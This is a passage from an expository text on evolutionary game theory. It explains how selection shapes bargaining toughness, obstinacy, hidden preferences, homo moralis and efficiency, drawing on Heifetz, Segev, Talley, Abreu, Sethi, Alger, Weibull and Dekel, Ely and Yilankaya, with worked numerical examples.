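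Now let the seller feel that the object is worth $100 more than it is. The seller asks $75 more than before. A buyer who can see the toughness bids $25 more, so the price in the sales that still take place rises by $50. Some sales are lost, because the buyer's value must now exceed the seller's by $325. On balance the seller gains. If the buyer could not see the toughness, bids would not rise, and the seller would merely be asking too much. The extra $25 is the commitment effect. The average gains to the seller are:

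| | Buyer is not tough | Buyer is tough by $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is not tough | $70.3 | $51.3 |
| Seller is tough by $100 | $74.0 | $54.0 |

The same reasoning applies to the buyer. Each side does better by being tough, whatever the other side's disposition, but both do worse when both are tough than when neither is, so their dispositions form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

To find how much toughness survives, let values run from 0 to 1 instead of from $0 to $1,000. Write ε for the seller's toughness and τ for the buyer's. The range of values over which the two can trade then shrinks from 1 to z = 1 − ε − τ. Heifetz, Segev and Talley assume that the two sides bargain over this narrower range exactly as they would have bargained over the full one. The probability of a trade then falls from P to Pz², and the seller's average gain, as the seller feels it, falls from U to Uz³. But every completed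 sale is really worth ε more to the seller than it feels. The seller's material payoff is therefore

Uz³ + Pz²ε.

Raising ε slightly from zero, when the buyer is not tough either, adds P to this and subtracts 3U for each unit of toughness. A little toughness therefore benefits the seller only if U/P, the seller's average gain per completed sale, is below 1/3. In the auction this gain is $250, less than a third of the $1,000 range, so a better price is worth the risk of losing some sales. If the average gain were more than $333, the risk would outweigh the better price.

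As toughness grows, each further increase loses more and more. The seller's payoff is highest where

(P − 3U)z = 2Pε.

The same holds for the buyer, with the buyer's average gain V in place of U. Solving the two together gives

ε = (P − 3U) / (P + 3(P − G)),

where G = U + V is the total gain. In the auction P is 9/32 and U and V are both 9/128, so the surviving toughness is 1/10 on each side, or $100. Heifetz and Segev prove that a population converges to this level from a wide range of starting points, under any payoff-monotonic dynamics.

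At that moderate level of toughness, a sale happens only if the buyer values the object at least $400 more than the seller does. This reduces the share of meetings that end in a sale by more than a third, from 28% to 18%, and the total gain per meeting by almost a quarter, from about $141 to $108.

In Heifetz and Segev's model, as in those of Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, people differ only in the strength of a single disposition. Heifetz and Segev prove their result for a particular class of bargaining procedures. Under a procedure that allowed only very profitable sales, the condition on U/P would fail and no toughness would survive.

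### Rules that change how tough people become

Because the surviving toughness depends on P and U, whoever changes the rules of bargaining also changes the bargainers. Heifetz, Segev and Talley use this to criticise reforms that take people's biases as fixed. Their formulas give the following results for the auction, with the gains from subsidies net of the tax that pays for them:

| Rule | Surviving toughness on each side | Average total gain per meeting |
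|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $100 | $108 |
| Subsidy of $167 to each side for a sale | $133 | $149 |
| Subsidy of $333 to each side for a sale | $167 | $167 |
| Sales only if the values differ by at least $500 | $0 | $83 |
| Each side owns half | $0 | $167 |

Economists have long proposed subsidizing bargains that would otherwise fail because both sides exaggerate. If nobody could become tough, paying each side $167 would be enough to bring about every sale in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does. But a subsidy also gives them more to bargain over, which makes toughness more rewarding. At $167, toughness grows to $133 and cancels most of the payment. Recovering all the sales takes a subsidy twice as large, half of which only offsets the toughness it encourages.

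Limits on which bargains are allowed have the opposite effect. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce very one-sided contracts, and some laws let consumers cancel a purchase within a cooling-off period. Heifetz, Segev and Talley suggest that such rules block deals in which the gains are small. If the law allowed a sale only when the buyer valued the object at least $500 more than the seller did, each completed sale would bring each side $333 on average, which is exactly the point at which toughness no longer raises a bargainer's profit. The rule would eliminate toughness, but it would also prevent so many sales that people would end up with less than tough bargainers get without the rule.

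The rule looks better if gains are measured as the bargainers feel them. Without the rule, tough bargainers feel an average total gain of only $72, because each side thinks it is giving up more than it is. With the rule, they feel the full $83. Heifetz, Segev and Talley call actual gains wealth and felt gains happiness, and find that the policy that is best for one is often not the best for the other. The subsidy that maximises happiness is only $56 for each side, partly because tough people do not much mind losing a sale. Selection in the model depends on wealth, so a population does not drift towards whatever makes its members feel better about their bargains.

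Shared ownership is the only one of these interventions that does well by both standards. Suppose the two sides own the object jointly, each names a price for the whole, and whoever names the higher price buys the other's share at the average of the two prices. With equal shares, neither knows in advance whether they will be buying or selling. An inflated sense of the object's value helps a seller and hurts a buyer, so on balance it gives no advantage, and toughness disappears. The object also always goes to the person who values it more. Uneven shares have much of the same effect. If one side owns a quarter, the surviving toughness is about $24. Heifetz, Segev and Talley cite experiments in which the endowment effect seemed to fade when owners had a weaker legal claim, such as a right to compensation instead of a right to refuse. These results fit the prediction, although they show people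 adjusting to a situation, not a population changing over generations.

### Better terms and more fighting

Countries or armed groups that fail to agree can end up at war. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, start from a standard bargaining model of conflict and let selection act on players' preferences about fighting. They find that irrational toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict. The biases that evolve inevitably lead to some fighting, and they resemble some that psychologists have documented.

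Suppose two sides dispute territory worth 10, each would win a war half the time, and fighting costs each of them 2. War is then worth 3 to each side, so two payoff maximisers would accept any division that gives each at least 3. If one side overvalues war by 2, it will fight unless it gets at least 5. The other side will still accept 3, so they can agree on any division that gives the tough side between 5 and 7. But if both sides overvalue war by 3, each insists on at least 6. No division can satisfy both, so they fight a war that is worth only 3 to each.

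The tough side in this example has no desire for the other side to suffer. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2015) also finds that selection makes players reject more of the possible peaceful divisions, but in small groups, where a rival's loss can be an advantage in itself.

### Obstinate types when rationality has a cost

Theorists often include obstinate types in bargaining models without asking why such people exist. In *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (working paper 2001, journal version 2003), Abreu and Sethi asked whether these types would survive beside rational players. Everybody in their model wants the same thing from an agreement, but rational players bear a penalty, which can be arbitrarily small, for their more sophisticated behaviour.

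Their players bargain over time and cannot see whether an opponent is obstinate. In *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of such models, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain that a rational player can therefore make the same demand as an obstinate type and hold out, hoping the other side will believe the player is obstinate and give in. When both sides do this, each waits for the other to concede.

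How long they wait depends on the demands. Suppose that two players are dividing 10, that each demands 7, and that money loses 10% of its value for every month of delay. A player who concedes gets 3 at once. Waiting another month costs 10% of that, or 0.3, and brings an extra 4 if the other side gives in. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other side concedes at a rate of at least 0.3/4, or 7.5% a month. If αᵢ and αⱼ are the shares that the two players demand and r is i's monthly rate of loss, j must concede at the rate

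r(1 − αⱼ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

In equilibrium, each rational player concedes just often enough to keep the other willing to wait. If neither side starts with a stronger reputation for obstinacy, each can expect no more than the 3 available on the first day. Obstinate types can thus cause long delays even when both players are only pretending to be obstinate. Two truly obstinate players with incompatible demands never agree.

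Abreu and Sethi call a population evolutionarily stable if every type in it earns the same and, after a few newcomers arrive, the original types earn more than the new population average. They show that every stable population contains obstinate types. If everyone were rational, an obstinate newcomer who demanded half could make the same agreements as everyone else and avoid the cost of being rational. This holds even if the cost is tiny, because sophistication is of little use when everyone is rational.

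Abreu and Sethi also show that only certain obstinate types can coexist. As Fanning and Wolitzky summarise it, a stable population that contains a type demanding some share α must also contain a type demanding 1 − α. If the surplus is 10 and some people always demand 7, others must always demand 3. These modest types protect the population from greedier ones, because somebody who demands 7 can always settle with them, while a newcomer who demands 8 cannot and so earns less. Fair types played this protective role in Ellingsen's model, and they fit the same pattern because a demand for exactly half is its own complement.

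But the result doesn't determine how tough people will be. If the cost of rationality is small enough, a stable population can form around any pair of complementary demands, such as 6 and 4 or 9 and 1. Abreu and Sethi say that outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus, and that obstinate types are most common near these two extremes. So the model explains why some stubborn people should always be around, but not why their demands should be near one half. DiGiovanni and colleagues also study competition between simple fixed behaviour and costly rationality, among players who face several different games.

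Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people pretend to be obstinate. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had people bargain with an opponent who might be another person or a computer with a fixed demand. Subjects imitated the computer's demand, and some asked from the start for the share that demand would leave them. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that many subjects nevertheless asked for an equal split, and that delays were longer than the theory predicts. Because the experimenters introduced the obstinate computers, the results are evidence about how people respond to obstinate types, and only indirectly about whether selection would produce any.

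### What fails, and what the other side can see

A tough preference can waste less of the surplus than a fixed demand, even when both prevent the same share of agreements. In the example with a sum of 8 or 12, greedy types prevent 36% of agreements and destroy 36% of the surplus, because they clash over large sums as often as over small ones. In the auction, toughness of $100 on each side also eliminates 36% of the sales that would otherwise have happened, but only 23% of the gains. A tough seller still sells when the buyer values the object far more than the seller does, so the lost sales are those with the smallest gains.

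The models also differ in what players can observe about their opponents. Ellingsen's sophisticated agents identify an obstinate demand exactly. In Heifetz and Segev's model, each side sees the other's toughness but has to guess the other's true value, so trades can fail. Abreu and Sethi's players hear a demand and have to infer from the delay whether the opponent will really hold to it. Obstinacy can still be advantageous in their model, even though nobody observes it directly.

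Whether such indirect evidence suffices depends on the structure of the game. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) found that tough behaviour survives in a two-stage game of simultaneous demands and may waste almost the whole surplus. In the ultimatum game, he found that selection eliminates toughness entirely unless the proposer can directly observe that the responder is committed to refusing low offers.

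## The case that hidden stubbornness confers no advantage

Ann's contract gained her nothing when Ben had not read it, and a stubborn preference that the other side cannot detect gains its holder nothing either. Opponents who don't know about a preference cannot back down because of it, so it affects its holder's material payoff only through the holder's own choices. A payoff maximiser already makes the best choices for that payoff, so someone with any other preference can at most do equally well.

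In Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's example of two firms, a firm that overestimated α by 1 gained 0.26 because its rival saw its overconfidence and cut back. If the rival cannot see it, the rival keeps producing 7.6. The overconfident firm then produces 8.1 and earns 57.51, which is 0.25 less than it would have earned by judging α correctly.

### Why play settles at a Nash equilibrium

In models with hidden preferences, observability, p, is 0. People cannot tell what type they have met, but they know how the population plays on average, and they choose whatever their own preferences rank highest against that average. Ely and Yilankaya proved in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences* (2001) that under selection on material payoffs, the population's aggregate play must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) also found that a stable outcome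 must be a Nash equilibrium when preferences are hidden, and that every strict equilibrium in which all players do the same thing is stable.

When types are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Suppose the population's average play is x, which everybody faces whatever their own preferences. If x is not a Nash equilibrium, some action b earns more against x than the population earns on average. Suppose a few newcomers then arrive who always choose b. Incumbents cannot recognize them and treat them differently, and a few arrivals hardly change the average play. As long as the incumbents' own play stays close to x, the newcomers earn nearly what b earned against x, which is more than the incumbents earn. The newcomers therefore spread, so x was not stable.

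Suppose, for instance, that 60% of all demands in the 7–3 game are for 7. Demanding 7 then earns 2.8, demanding 3 earns 3.8, and the population averages 3.2. A newcomer who always demands 3 does better than the average, whatever preferences lie behind the incumbents' demands. Newcomers can beat the average by always making one of the two demands unless exactly 40% of demands are for 7.

The other half of the result concerns an action a that is the only best reply to itself. Newcomers who also choose a earn the same as the incumbents. Those who choose something else earn less whenever they meet an incumbent, and they could make up the loss only by meeting one another. That almost never happens while they are rare, so the incumbents stay ahead.

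This reasoning holds even if the equilibrium is wasteful. For example, suppose two heirs are dividing an estate and each can bring a lawyer. An heir with a lawyer ends up with 4 after fees, whatever the other does. An heir without one gets 5 if the other has none either, but only 1 against a lawyer. If everybody brings a lawyer, everybody earns 4. If 10% of the population are newcomers who come without lawyers, they average 1.4, because they face a lawyer nine times out of ten. They would do better if they could find one another, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that even a slight chance p of recognising preferences can upset a wasteful equilibrium, though the equilibrium with lawyers is stable when p is 0.

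### Stubborn people in an equilibrium population

Hidden preferences need not end up selfish, because the theorem restricts only how people behave. A stubborn person who happens to behave as the equilibrium requires loses nothing.

Suppose that a share s of the population in the 7–3 game always demands 7, that the rest are payoff maximisers, and that nobody can tell them apart. If s is below 0.4, payoff maximisers demand 7 just often enough to bring the overall frequency up to 40%. They do so with probability

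(0.4 − s) / (1 − s).

Each additional obstinate type makes them demand 7 a little less often. Once s reaches 0.4, they never demand it and cannot offset further increases in s.

| Obstinate share | Payoff maximisers demand 7 | Obstinate types earn | Payoff maximisers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% of the time | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 20% of the time | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 40% | never | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 50% | never | 3.5 | 4.0 |
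| 60% | never | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The share of obstinate types therefore shrinks if it exceeds 40% of the population. Below that, selection neither helps nor hurts them, and their share can drift between 0 and 40%. In every such population, 40% of demands are for 7, so an observer who recorded only demands could not tell whether the people demanding 7 were stubborn or merely calculating.

Within that range, hidden stubborn types gain no advantage over their neighbours, but unlike visible ones, they don't lower the average payoff. Clashes are no more frequent than they would be if everyone were a payoff maximiser.

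In other games, selection does act on preferences. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) studies populations that divide into many subgroups to interact. It finds that when people cannot see one another's preferences, payoff maximisers take over from any starting mix in a large set of environments, and resist small invasions in practically every standard one. The material payoff in the model is strictly concave in a player's own action, so it has a single peak, as it does for the two firms. A distorted preference then usually moves its holder away from the peak, and selection acts on the lower payoff. In the 7–3 equilibrium, however, both demands earn 4.2, so a preference for one of them does not lower its holder's payoff.

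### Threats that nobody tests

The ultimatum game has Nash equilibria that depend on threats. Suppose the proposer divides 10 and can offer 5 or 1, and 60% of responders are avengers, who would refuse 1. Proposers cannot tell which responders are avengers. A proposer who offers 1 earns 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 on average, less than the 5 from an even split, so all proposers offer 5. Avengers never have to refuse an offer, and they earn as much as other responders.

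This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is fragile. If proposers offer 1 by mistake once in a hundred times, each avenger gives up 1 each time, and so earns an average of 0.01 less per offer than a responder who accepts every offer. The avengers' share slowly falls. When it drops below four ninths, or about 44%, proposers do better by offering 1. Avengers then refuse every offer and die out.

Game theorists call an equilibrium perfect if it survives small mistakes of this sort. Ely and Yilankaya found that, under weak additional assumptions about the evolutionary process, the population plays a perfect equilibrium. In this ultimatum game, that means proposers make low offers and responders accept them. Poulsen's result for the ultimatum game fits this reasoning. A disposition to refuse bad offers can therefore die out even if it is harmless as long as nobody makes one.

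### When like meets like

All this assumes that people meet at random, so that newcomers are no more likely than anyone else to meet other newcomers. In practice, people deal disproportionately with relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who may have picked up the same preferences from the same source. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences private but dropped random matching, and found that selection no longer gave payoff maximisers a special advantage.

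Their index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that an incumbent meets an incumbent minus the probability that a newcomer meets an incumbent, as newcomers become extremely rare. Incumbents then almost always meet each other, so σ is in effect the chance that a newcomer meets another newcomer. Under random matching it is 0. Between siblings it is 1/2 if each child takes its preferences from one parent at random, because two siblings then have an even chance of taking after the same parent. It can also be positive among unrelated people, as in Alger and Weibull's example of a teacher who changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100. If graduates find a business partner among their classmates half the time, the index is about 0.2.

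Write π(x, y) for the material payoff from playing x against y. The preference that does best under assortative matching has the form

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x).

Alger and Weibull call a person with this utility function *homo moralis*, and κ, which lies between 0 and 1, the degree of morality. The first term is the person's own material payoff. The second is the payoff the person would get if the opponent acted the same way, so it rewards doing what would be best if everyone did it. With κ at 0 the person maximises their own material payoff, and with κ at 1 the person follows something like Kant's categorical imperative.

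Selection favours the preference whose κ equals σ. A rare newcomer who plays x in a population that plays y meets another newcomer with probability σ and an incumbent otherwise, and so earns (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x) on average. A person with κ = σ maximises this same average, so incumbents with κ = σ already play what would be best for a newcomer. Alger and Weibull prove that such incumbents earn strictly more than any rare newcomers who play differently, provided that the incumbents have only one best reply to their own strategy. They also prove that a preference is unstable if its holders settle on a single strategy that no one with κ = σ would settle on, as long as newcomers can be committed to any strategy.

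In the 7–3 game, their formula has such people demand 7 with probability 0.4(1 − σ)/(1 + σ):

| Index of assortativity | Demands for 7 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random matching) | 40% | 4.2 |
| 0.2 (the business graduates) | 27% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 (siblings) | 13% | 4.9 |
| 1 (like meets only like) | 0% | 5.0 |

Assortative matching thus undermines the payoff maximiser without helping the obstinate type. An obstinate newcomer among siblings meets an obstinate sibling half the time and earns nothing from those meetings, so its average payoff is only about 3.0.

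The ultimatum game is less clear-cut. Alger and Weibull make each player proposer or responder with equal probability, and find that a game between two partly moral players typically has several possible outcomes, always including an equal split. If κ is 1, the equal split is the only outcome. Alger and Weibull (2012), the working-paper version, note that *homo moralis* may reject positive offers. Assortative matching might therefore preserve some willingness to refuse bad offers, even when other players can't observe that willingness.

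In a given kind of interaction, the degree of morality depends on who meets whom, not on the payoffs. If people can tell one kind of interaction from another, the same person could be accommodating with family and quite selfish in a market. If people can recognise group membership but not individual preferences, the theory predicts some morality within groups and none between them. It therefore predicts that strangers from different groups will bargain as payoff maximisers.

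People also choose their partners, and their choices can reveal preferences that nobody could see beforehand. In Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2025), two people may leave their current partners if both prefer to play together on agreed terms. Some people may care about the pair's total material payoff, but only when their partner has the same preference. They get nothing out of any other match, so they have strong reasons to leave one, and their willingness to leave helps to identify them. They end up together, and newcomers who sometimes waste part of the total cannot displace them. Payoff maximisers who are equally exclusive can be stable only if every Nash equilibrium of the material game yields the highest possible total. The 7–3 game fails this condition because its mixed equilibrium yields an average total of 8.4 out of 10.

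### Small populations and mistaken beliefs

Ok and Vega-Redondo's result holds only if the number of subgroups is large. In a small population, a lone newcomer can meet only incumbents, while an incumbent may meet either type, so σ is slightly negative. If 11 people all play the 7–3 game with one another, σ is −0.1, and the same formula gives a share of demands for 7 of about 49% instead of 40%. Harming others can then be an advantage, as it was for the vengeful responder in a group of 10, and the case for spite builds on this effect.

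The argument also relies on payoff maximisers knowing how others play. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, points out that people who learn only from their own experience may never discover what would have happened if they had acted differently. She assumes that players reach a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs match what that player observes but may be wrong about situations that never arise.

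Her example is a short centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. If the first player stops at once, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the first player continues, the second can stop, which gives them 0 and 2. If the second also continues, the first chooses between final payoffs of 3 and 1 or 2 and 4. Altruists, who maximise the sum of the two payoffs, always continue and finally choose 2 and 4. Selfish players expect others to stop or to take the 3, so they stop at their first opportunity and never find out that altruists would have acted differently. If players are equally likely to take either role, altruists earn 3q on average, where q is their share of the population, and selfish players earn 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore spread once they exceed a quarter of the population, even though nobody can see who is an altruist.

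The selfish players lose out because they are misinformed. A well-informed payoff maximiser would still do at least as well as anyone else. In bargaining, too, a proposer who has only ever offered half cannot know how many responders would have accepted less. How well the theorem describes a real population depends partly on how often people experiment or watch others.

### Samuelson's challenge

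In the same bargaining game, then, stubbornness is an advantage if the modeller sets p at 1 but not if the modeller sets it at 0. In his introduction to a symposium on the evolution of preferences, Samuelson (2001) took this dependence as a challenge to the whole indirect approach. Gamba quotes his condition for meeting the challenge, that observability be "endogenously determined within the model". In other words, a theorist who derives stubbornness from selection should also derive people's ability to recognise it.

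Setting p at 0 removes the need to explain recognition, but the approach then adds little of its own. Alger and Weibull show that where people with κ = σ have a single best reply to their own way of playing, selection on hidden preferences leads to the same behaviour as selection directly on strategies. Robson and Samuelson (2011) concluded that the indirect approach with unobservable preferences describes evolution differently but "leads to no new results". They proposed letting signals of preferences evolve together with people's reactions to them. In the 7–3 game, a payoff maximiser who could pass for an obstinate type among other payoff maximisers would earn 7 instead of 4.2, so selection would also favour convincing imitations.

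## The case that selection favours efficient outcomes over toughness

When types are visible in the 7–3 game, obstinate players and payoff maximisers settle at payoffs of about 3.6 each, though all would get 5 if everybody demanded 3. Neither type can displace the other, but the model includes only these two types. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, let newcomers have any preference over outcomes and found that if players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient.

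### Letting every preference compete

In the model, members of a large population meet at random in pairs and play a symmetric game with finitely many actions. A preference can be any utility function over the outcomes, so one player might like a clash at 7–7 best and another might not care what happens. Each player sees the opponent's preference with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each preference is.

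A configuration is a mix of preferences and an equilibrium that describes how their holders play. It is balanced if every preference in the mix earns the same average material payoff, so that selection does not change the mix. The 7–3 population with 48% obstinate types is balanced.

To test a balanced configuration, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya add a few newcomers with a different preference. The enlarged population may have several equilibria, and they concentrate on "focal" ones, in which incumbents treat each other as before. When p is below 1, a few newcomers can slightly change what everyone expects from an unidentified opponent, so behaviour only has to stay close to what it was. The configuration is stable if sufficiently rare newcomers do not earn more than the incumbents in any of these equilibria. Newcomers may earn the same, so a stable configuration can contain people who behave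 alike for different reasons.

A strategy is efficient here if no other strategy gives a higher material payoff when both players use it. If both players in the 7–3 game demand 7 with probability q and 3 otherwise, each earns 5(1 − q²) on average. This is highest when q is 0, so the efficient outcome is for both to demand 3, which gives them 5 each.

### The secret handshake

The argument that selection works against inefficient outcomes goes back to Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Robson studied fixed strategies in games that have several evolutionarily stable strategies with different payoffs. He introduced a mutant that carries a costless signal and checks whether its opponent carries it too. The mutant plays the incumbents' strategy against opponents without the signal, so it does as well as they do, and plays the higher-payoff strategy against other mutants. The mutants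 therefore earn more than the incumbents and spread. Robson called the signal a secret handshake because the incumbents do not notice it.

When p is 1, the incumbents notice newcomers. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, explain why this makes no difference in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model. Incumbents care about outcomes, not about whom they are playing, so if a newcomer behaves towards them as another incumbent would, their usual behaviour is still a best reply.

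Newcomers who don't care about the outcome can exploit this. Every action is a best reply for them, so there is an equilibrium in which they copy an incumbent type against incumbents and play efficiently with each other. They then earn as much as that type does when they meet incumbents, and more than the incumbents' average when they meet each other.

In the population with 48% obstinate types, such newcomers could demand 7 from every incumbent, as the obstinate types do, and 3 from one another. They would earn 3.6 against incumbents, the same as obstinate types, and 5 against each other. If they make up 10% of the population and the incumbents keep their old proportions, newcomers average 3.8, payoff maximisers 3.6 and obstinate types 3.3. Newcomers could do better by giving way to the obstinate types, but copying them is enough to destabilise the population.

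The population of overconfident firms in Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's example is open to the same attack. Newcomers could produce 8 against the incumbents, as every firm there does, and earn 56, but produce 6.33 against each other and earn about 60.2. Such newcomers cannot arise in the model because its firms can differ only in how confident they are.

### Who can keep a population at 3–3

The efficient outcome also has to withstand newcomers. Payoff maximisers can't sustain 3–3, because each would demand 7 from an opponent who was sure to demand 3. People who always demand 3 can't sustain it either, because an obstinate newcomer would get 7 from each of them.

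A population of "guarded types", who demand 3 only when the opponent is certain to do so, can stay at 3–3. Suppose they get a utility of 1 when both players demand 7 and 0 from every other outcome. Against a certain 3, they are indifferent between their demands, so they are willing to demand 3. If there is any chance that the opponent will demand 7, they prefer to demand 7 too.

A newcomer who demands 7 from the guarded types, however rarely, always faces a demand of 7 and averages less than 3. A newcomer who always demands 3 earns at most 5. Newcomers also average at most 5 against one another, so they cannot overtake the guarded types. The guarded types have to be this strict because a newcomer who demanded 7 one time in ten would average 5.2 if they tolerated it.

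Guarded types meet the definition of stubborn preferences because they would rather get nothing than accept 3 from someone who demands 7. At least two sevenths of the population must refuse a known demand of 7, or an obstinate newcomer would average more than 5. Selection for efficiency therefore eliminates demands for 7 but not the willingness to refuse them. An observer would see only people who demand 3 and might think they are soft.

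Stubbornness is easier to see when players can demand exactly half. Suppose two players share 10, and each can demand any whole number. Each gets their demand if the demands total 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. If both demand 5, a player who raises their demand gets nothing and one who lowers it gets less, so demanding 5 is a strict equilibrium. It is also efficient, because two players cannot average more than 5 each. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove that an efficient strict equilibrium is stable when preferences are observable, which implies that a population that insists on exactly half is stable.

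This agrees with Ellingsen's result for fair types but is open to the same doubt, because sophisticated agents can still accumulate by chance until greedy types can invade. The stability test adds a few newcomers to a given population, and doesn't cover the cumulative effect of harmless groups drifting in one after another.

### When people recognise each other only sometimes

If p is below 1, newcomers cannot always recognise one another. When newcomers are rare, an unidentified opponent is almost certainly an incumbent, so newcomers usually have to treat it as one.

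Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's main results for this case concern outcomes in which everybody takes the same action. If such an outcome is inefficient, it is unstable when p is close enough to 1. If it is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, it is unstable when p is close enough to 0. The conclusions for full observability and no observability therefore mostly still hold after small changes in p. The exception is inefficient strict equilibria, which are stable when p is 0 but in some cases unstable at any p above 0.

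Their example is a game in which two players each choose A or B. The table gives the payoff to the row player.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 6 | 0 |
| Play B | 5 | 2 |

Everybody plays B and earns 2, although they would earn 6 if they all played A. Newcomers play A when they recognise another newcomer, and B otherwise. If p is 0.1, two newcomers who meet both play A in 1% of cases and both play B in 81%. In another 9% of cases, a given newcomer plays A alone and gets 0, and in the remaining 9% the other one does and the given newcomer gets 5. The average is

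0.01 × 6 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.13.

Newcomers earn 2 against incumbents, just as incumbents do. Two newcomers average 2 + p + 3p², which is more than 2 however small p is, so newcomers earn more than incumbents overall.

The newcomers succeed because even when they fail to coordinate and only one of them plays A, they get 5 between them (0 and 5), while two incumbents get 4. In other games, failed attempts to coordinate lower the pair's total. In the earlier example of two heirs dividing an estate, the heirs get 5 between them if only one brings a lawyer, compared with 8 if both do. Newcomers who go without a lawyer only when they recognise each other average 4 − 3p + 4p², which is above 4 only if p is above 0.75. The wasteful habit of bringing lawyers can therefore survive even when newcomers often recognise each other.

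Even where newcomers succeed at a very low p, selection in their favour may be weak. In the game with A and B, newcomers who make up 1% of the population have an average payoff of 2.0013 when p is 0.1, against 2 for the incumbents. If looking for the signal reduced the newcomers' average payoff by more than about 0.0013, they would do worse than the incumbents.

Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, found that the result also depends on how accurately players observe each other's preferences. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, a player who sees the opponent's preferences always sees them correctly. Pardo proves that if the signal of those preferences is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often players receive it. The working-paper version, *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (2015), traces the fragility of strict equilibria to the assumption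 that players never observe preferences incorrectly.

In the game with A and B, a newcomer who mistakes an incumbent for another newcomer plays A and gets 0 instead of 2. Suppose that newcomers still receive signals in 10% of meetings, and that a wrong signal shows the preference of a random member of the population. Rare newcomers then gain only if they are right at least about 63% of the time when they think they have met another newcomer. If they receive a signal in every meeting, they still have to be right about 46% of the time. If people instead mistook incumbents for newcomers at a fixed rate, most apparent newcomers would be incumbents whenever real ones were rare enough, and the handshake would fail.

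### Why 3–3 needs full observability

Imperfect recognition can also undermine efficient outcomes. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be stable only when players always see each other's preferences (p = 1). In that case, people who cooperate only with those certain to cooperate can protect themselves from defectors. But if they cannot identify some opponents, the presence of a few defectors is enough to make them defect against all of those opponents. If they are willing to cooperate with people who might defect, newcomers can profit by defecting occasionally.

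The 7–3 game has the same problem, because 3 is not a best reply to 3 in material payoffs. Suppose p is 0.99 and one newcomer in a thousand always demands 7. A guarded type who cannot identify an opponent sees a small chance that the opponent will demand 7, and so demands 7 too. Other guarded types know this can happen, so they can no longer be certain that even someone they recognise as guarded will demand 3. They also demand 7, and agreement breaks down throughout the population.

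The mixture that payoff maximisers play is no safer. Suppose that p is 0.1 and that payoff maximisers demand 7 in 40% of their meetings. Newcomers can demand 7 when they recognise an incumbent, 3 when they recognise another newcomer, and 7 a third of the time when they don't recognise their opponent. Incumbents still face a demand of 7 in 40% of these meetings, so they have no reason to change their behaviour. But newcomers demand 7 of each other only 30% of the time, so they average 4.55 against each other, compared with 4.2 against incumbents.

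The same method works against any population of a single type whose members sometimes demand 7. So when p lies strictly between 0 and 1, no population of a single type is stable in the 7–3 game. A mixture of types might be stable, but Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's results for intermediate p don't settle this, because they cover only outcomes in which everyone takes the same action.

An efficient outcome that is also a strict equilibrium, such as an equal split when players can demand exactly half, does not have this weakness. People who insist on 5 do not need to know whom they have met. A newcomer gets at most 5 from them and, on average, at most 5 from other newcomers, whatever p is. The case for efficiency in bargaining is therefore much stronger when there is an obvious fair demand that nobody can profitably exceed than when each side can gain by exploiting the other's restraint.

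### What the stability test takes for granted

A configuration fails the test if newcomers earn more in just one of the focal equilibria. But newcomers who don't care about the outcome have no particular reason to play that one. They could instead demand 7 of each other and earn nothing from those meetings. So the test shows only that newcomers could displace a population, and an inefficient population might last a long time while successive newcomers fail to coordinate. Newcomers also have to tell opponents apart and treat them differently, which may reduce their payoffs, and the argument does not allow for incumbents learning to fake the handshake.

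Some games have no stable population of a single type even when all preferences are visible. Suppose that some of the unclaimed money in the 7–3 game goes to waste, so that two players who both demand 3 get 4 each instead of 5. The best common strategy is then to demand 7 with probability 1/6, which gives each player about 4.17 on average. This mixture is unstable, as is anything less efficient. To randomise like this, incumbents must be indifferent between the two demands when an opponent demands 7 exactly one time in six. If they are not always indifferent, they prefer to demand 3 when the opponent demands 7 either slightly more or slightly less often than that. A newcomer who shifts slightly in that direction therefore always faces a demand of 3 and averages about 4.5. If incumbents are always indifferent, there is an equilibrium in which they demand 3 against a newcomer who always demands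 7.

"Efficient" also has a narrow meaning in this example. If one player demanded 7 and the other 3, they would share the full 10 and average 5, more than the 4.17 from the efficient mixture. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's standard excludes this split because it compares only cases where both players use the same strategy, and strangers without roles cannot agree on who gets the 7.

### Incumbents who care whom they face

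The handshake works because incumbents do not penalise newcomers for being new. Herold and Kuzmics let preferences depend on the opponent's type as well as on the outcome, and keep almost everything else in the model the same. They find that when p is close enough to 1, any symmetric way of playing can be stable if it gives players more than their minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is the average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

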